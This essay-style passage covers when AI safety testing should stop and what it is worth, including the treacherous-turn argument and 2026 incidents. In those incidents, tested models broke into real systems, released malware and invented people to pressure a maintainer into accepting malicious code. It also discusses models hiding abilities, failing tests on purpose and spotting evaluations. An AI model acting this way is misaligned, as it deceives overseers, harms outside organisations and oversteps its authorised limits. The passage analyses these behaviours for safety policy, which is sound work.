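The strength of a clean result depends on the number of runs. If 3,000 independent runs show no attempt, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. With 300 runs, the limit would be about 1 per cent. They would need about 30 million clean runs to show that the rate was below 1 in 10 million. "No risk" is therefore useless as an exit condition, and even a very strict threshold may be impossible to check. The model might also behave differently when it is being tested, in which case more runs of the same kind would not help.

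The rule for incomplete evidence matters just as much. If the company released the model automatically after eight weeks, its managers could get the result they wanted by working slowly. But the inquiry would never end if the company kept investigating until the evidence was complete. Munthe's O5 avoids both problems by requiring people to make a decision at the exit point while leaving them free to decide against using the technology.

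An exit point can also be a condition for stopping a dangerous test early. When an alert went off before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had much less to decide under a written rule that any unauthorised internet access ends the test.

The company cannot specify a passing result for a danger that nobody has listed. It can still limit the time and money it spends on the search, and state in advance that it will extend the search if its specialists find behaviour they cannot explain. Stopping then means only that the company has searched for as long as it planned to.

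The people who set the exit point should not gain from an early release. A company's researchers know best which tests are informative, but its managers lose money every week the model is delayed. The researchers could propose the tests, and a board committee or an outside body could approve the exit point and any change to it. An outside body would need access to the results to tell whether the company had met the condition.

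### Whether companies keep to their limits

At least one inquiry in 2026 reached a clear end. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, describes a "Critical" level of hacking skill. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach this level. After collecting more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra did, and therefore required stronger safeguards. The company could answer the question because it had defined the threshold beforehand. The answer did not settle whether the safeguards would be sufficient.

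Two weeks earlier, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that can rewrite its thresholds while a model is approaching them can also weaken them, although it is sensible to revise rules after a serious incident, and OpenAI showed some care by adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. Responsibility for the rules was also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained.

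By November, OpenAI had tied the inquiry to stages. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards. This process is close to Munthe's idea of a plan with conditions at each step, although the word "may" leaves it unclear when the group and the committee have to be involved.

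Anthropic has published a goal that comes closer to a complete exit point. In February 2026, it set a target of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal had a date, a standard of comparison and a required report, so the researchers knew what would count as finishing. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and it retires goals that it has "meaningfully modified".

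Its later limits on the pace of development are less precise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. This is meant to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement.

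Anthropic will review the six-week delay in January and extend it if not satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. It is meanwhile moving more than 100 additional people to work on safety and related problems. Having a review date makes it more likely that somebody will reconsider the decision. But "satisfied" could mean almost anything, and the company will be under pressure to be satisfied. It went public on 19 November and was briefly worth $2 trillion, and its chief executive describes the delays as costly.

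A written standard for how much progress on safety is enough would help, and Anthropic may produce one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy on how fast AI development should proceed. If the policy includes such a standard, and Anthropic publishes it before reviewing the delay, outsiders will be able to check the decision against it.

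OpenAI's condition for pursuing self-improving AI includes no date and no test for whether it has been met. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI adds that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choices. Someone who thinks no evidence could be sufficient can read this as a permanent ban, while someone in a hurry can declare the condition met next year.

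| Limit | What ends it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's goal for testing its safeguards | Matching or beating the bug bounty | Partly, from what Anthropic publishes |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | A review in January | The date, but not whether progress is satisfactory |
| Anthropic's waiting period for new models | 14 days | Only if they know when training finished |
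| OpenAI's stages of development | A safety review at each stage | Only if OpenAI shares the evidence |
| OpenAI's condition for self-improving AI | The ability to do it "safely" | No, until somebody defines "safely" |

A fixed period is the easiest limit to check, but it is a poor measure of knowledge on its own, because 14 days will pass whether or not anyone learns anything. A test of what people have learned is more useful, but the company has more room to interpret the result in its own favour. Combining the two, as Anthropic did for its safeguards, works best when an outsider judges whether the company has passed. Scripps News reports that Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or independent organisations. Requiring those bodies to approve any change to an exit point as well would prevent a company from moving it alone.

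## When seeking or awaiting evidence does harm

An inquiry with a clear plan and a sensible stopping point can still leave people worse off than no inquiry would. The results may reassure people about a dangerous system, harm may spread while officials wait for an answer, or the tests may injure someone.

### Tests that an AI could fool

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that a powerful AI could be dangerous even if people kept it in a closed environment, watched how it behaved in many simulated situations, and released it only if it behaved well. An AI whose goals conflicted with ours might realise that people were testing it, behave well until they released it, and pursue its real goals once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". The AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose so that people underestimated it.

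*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (John Danaher, 2015) compares this argument with a debate about God. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God probably does not exist, because so much suffering seems pointless. "Sceptical theists" reply that humans understand too little to tell whether suffering that seems pointless really is. According to Danaher, Bostrom's argument similarly implies that we can't conclude an AI is safe just because it seems safe.

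The sceptical theists' reply has an awkward consequence. If any suffering might serve a greater good that people cannot understand, someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree cannot tell whether helping would do more good than harm, even though she obviously should help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could lead to a similar paralysis, because if an AI can hide its abilities, existing AIs may be hiding theirs now. His examples were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson.

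He offers two opposite conclusions without choosing between them. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd, because engineers rely on the past behaviour of machines all the time, and refusing to do so resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is that Bostrom is right and should be even more worried than he is. People would then have to shut down AI research, because they could not recognise a safe system or tell whether its early benefits would last.

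The comparison with the sunrise is weaker now than it was in 2015, because researchers have seen AI models respond to being tested, while the sun does not respond to being watched. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, behave differently when they do, and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release. This does not show that any model has a long-term plan to deceive people, since training may simply have rewarded good behavior in tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control.

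### What a clean result is worth

Neither of Danaher's conclusions follows from the possibility of deception. Good behaviour is evidence of safety whenever a dangerous AI is less likely to show it than a safe one. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a safe system always passes the test. Some dangerous systems hide perfectly and always pass too, while the rest pass any one test 20 per cent of the time. The table shows the remaining probability that the system is dangerous.

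| Share of dangerous systems that can hide | Chance of danger after one pass | Chance of danger after many passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Testing is worthless only if every dangerous system can hide that it is dangerous. If some can't, testing reduces the danger, but the danger from those that can will remain, because they will pass every further test of the same kind. A company that ran a thousand such tests and treated each pass as new evidence of safety would become far too confident.

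Bad test results are also still credible when a treacherous turn is possible. If an AI attacks someone during a test, its developers have learned that it can, whatever else it may be hiding. The argument therefore gives developers reason to distrust reassuring results, but not to stop testing. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that failing to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

To get below the level in the table, researchers need methods that do not rely on behaviour alone. They can study a model's internal computations, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If such a method detected half of the systems that can hide, it would reduce the 5.3 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Bostrom anticipated such methods too, and suggested that a clever enough AI might adjust its thinking if it suspected people were observing it. Developers can also restrict what a system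 can reach, which protects people even from an AI that has fooled its testers, provided the restrictions hold.

### Waiting while the technology spreads

Officials who find the evidence inconclusive face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues' report illustrates the delay, since it appeared in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. By the end of July, AI agents had attacked several real organisations.

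The evidence dilemma is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma, which Kolt's principles were meant to escape. Collingridge was concerned with the power that people lose by waiting, and the evidence dilemma gives equal weight to the mistakes they may make by hurrying. AI is already well past its earliest stage. When the Report appeared, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

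A cheap measure that speeds up learning can be better than either waiting or acting at once. Suppose a new type of AI system has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw. The flaw would cause damage of 1 in the first year, and the damage would double each year as more people used the system. A strict rule would prevent all the damage but forgo benefits worth 2 a year. Conclusive evidence will take five years, or three if companies have to report problems, which would cost them 0.2 a year.

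| Policy | Expected cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Wait for the evidence | 15.5 |
| Impose the strict rule at once | 10 |
| Require reports, then impose the strict rule if the flaw is real | 6.1 |

The last figure is the sum of 3.5 for damage in the first three years, 0.6 for the reports, and 2 for the even chance of needing the strict rule in the remaining two years. If the reports did not bring the evidence any sooner, their only effect would be to add 1 to the cost of waiting. If the flaw could cause an irreversible disaster in the first year, even three years would be too long to wait.

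### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they make major AI policy commitments. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to get.

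Casper and colleagues point out that industries have often demanded more evidence as a way to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print his words beside similar ones from a 1990 paper on climate change and a 2024 letter opposing a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run its campaign of delay and later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

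The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove the researchers wrong. Tobacco companies asked for more evidence when there was already a great deal, whereas the evidence about some AI risks is thin. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed them, but the ties do not by themselves make its argument unsound.

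Their stronger argument is that the available evidence is biased, so waiting for it leads officials to neglect some risks more than others. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Researchers can also detect a language model's openly prejudiced statements more easily than its subtler associations. A good record can mask the risk of a rare disaster, as it did with *Challenger*, which completed nine successful missions before its last. Officials who insist on evidence of harm will therefore be slowest to act on risks that companies conceal, that are hard to measure, or that have no precedent.

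Companies may even have a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own products. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible danger can help the other side in a lawsuit, so a company may avoid investigating in order to have no such evidence to hand over. Compulsory documentation would weaken this incentive.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules immediately. They list fifteen goals for such rules, including registering powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection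 for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the fifteen and Britain one.

One objection is that the information could lead to stricter regulation later. The reply is that the evidence would then have persuaded policymakers, which is the point of evidence-based policy. The reply to concerns about the burdens is less convincing. Registering a model involves little more than paperwork, but an independent assessment takes skilled staff and may put outsiders at risk, as some tests did in 2026.

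Bommasani's side has since moved closer to this position. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate evidence as well as use it. When experts disagree about a risk, policymakers can respond by looking for ways to get evidence faster. In Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy*, Bommasani acknowledges that evidence-based policy has failed in other fields.

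*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also broadens the meaning of evidence to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience, so officials do not have to wait for an observed harm. The report stresses the importance of early opportunities to make policy and favours independent checks on companies' safety claims.

By 2026 the two sides agreed on so much that Casper and Bommasani were both in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. They still seem to differ over how much evidence a government needs before it imposes a costly restriction, and neither side has proposed a figure. They agree that governments can start collecting evidence before that question is settled.

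### Tests that reached real people and organisations

Munthe counts the risks that an inquiry creates among the downsides of precaution. In 2026, several AI tests created such risks for people who had nothing to do with the tests.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, so a check of a thousand random runs would probably have found nothing. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environment.

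In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 released malware that ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company. An unreleased research model broke into the third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

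Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. The incidents also led to a temporary halt in AI training, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

For most of each run, the models treated real systems as part of a simulation. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Bostrom worried about an AI that behaves well because it knows people are testing it, whereas these models did harm largely because they wrongly thought they were in a test. A model that behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was in a test would avoid both problems.

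Anthropic observes that only the newest of the three models stopped, which would be encouraging if newer models generally did so. It rightly adds that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs involving seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

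In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. A person spotted the code and refused it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, stopped related evaluations, and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

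Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, but this rate is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules.

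AISI published its findings on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that a second independent tester reported more cases the same day, and that the models sometimes compromised outside systems.

Anthropic's intrusions resulted from a mistake, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A decision about how to test can therefore become dangerous even if nobody changes the test.

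Without the tests, people might have first learned of this behaviour from an attack outside a laboratory. But researchers could have learned most of this without real victims, since a well-designed simulation could have shown the same willingness to deceive. Pausing the tests also meant that nobody was learning about these abilities in the meantime. A company that stops testing a model for safety reasons should also postpone any decision that depends on the results.

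### Research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can also do harm by helping developers build more powerful systems. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that many benchmarks, or standard tests, meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured their general capabilities. A company that improved its score on such a benchmark might believe it had made its model safer when it had mainly made it more capable. Developers also use benchmarks as targets, so a good test of a dangerous skill could help someone train a model in that skill.

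An improvement in safety can increase total harm if it encourages wider use. For example, if researchers halve the chance that each AI system causes an accident, and companies respond by deploying three times as many systems, the expected number of accidents rises by half. The benefits of the extra systems might still outweigh the harm from the additional accidents.

The size of this effect depends on the kind of research. Making agents more reliable at long tasks helps almost anyone who wants to use them, including criminals. Learning to detect rogue agents, or to restrict what they can access, adds less to what agents can do. Researchers can also disclose a weakness without publishing instructions for exploiting it, although this makes their work harder for other scientists to check.

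### When an inquiry is worth its own risk

The risk of a test depends on how often its containment fails. In the earlier example, a company's AI system had a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous system would do damage of 1,000. A test was worth about 3 to the company. If the test costs 2 in money and delay, the net gain is about 1. If a dangerous system would do the same damage whenever containment failed, containment that always failed would add an expected loss of 5, so the test is worth running only if containment fails less than one time in five.

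That limit is generous because the company would otherwise release the system untested. A test that could not change any decision would have no benefit to justify its risk.

The calculation also has to include harm to outsiders. The novices in the laboratory trial on AI and biology agreed to take part and were paid, but nobody asked the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. A tester who ignored those organisations' losses would underestimate the harm of testing and run too many dangerous tests.

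Besides being worth more than its full price, an inquiry should meet several practical conditions:

- No safer method would answer the same question. AISI now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access, instead of allowing it by default.
- Someone monitors the test as it runs and can stop it. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company did not discover it until July.
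- People can recover from the worst accident the test could cause. A company can replace stolen passwords, but nobody may be able to retrieve a model that has copied itself to other computers. A test that could itself cause an existential catastrophe would make sense only if people already faced that danger and the test was likely to reduce it.
- The testers decide in advance what a clean result will permit. If a model may recognise tests, good behaviour alone might justify a small trial with close supervision but not a worldwide release.
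- People have some protection while they wait for the answer. A company can keep a new system off the market, and a government can require incident reports before it has enough evidence for stricter rules.

Testers need to check these conditions again for each new model, because containment that was adequate for one may not hold the next.
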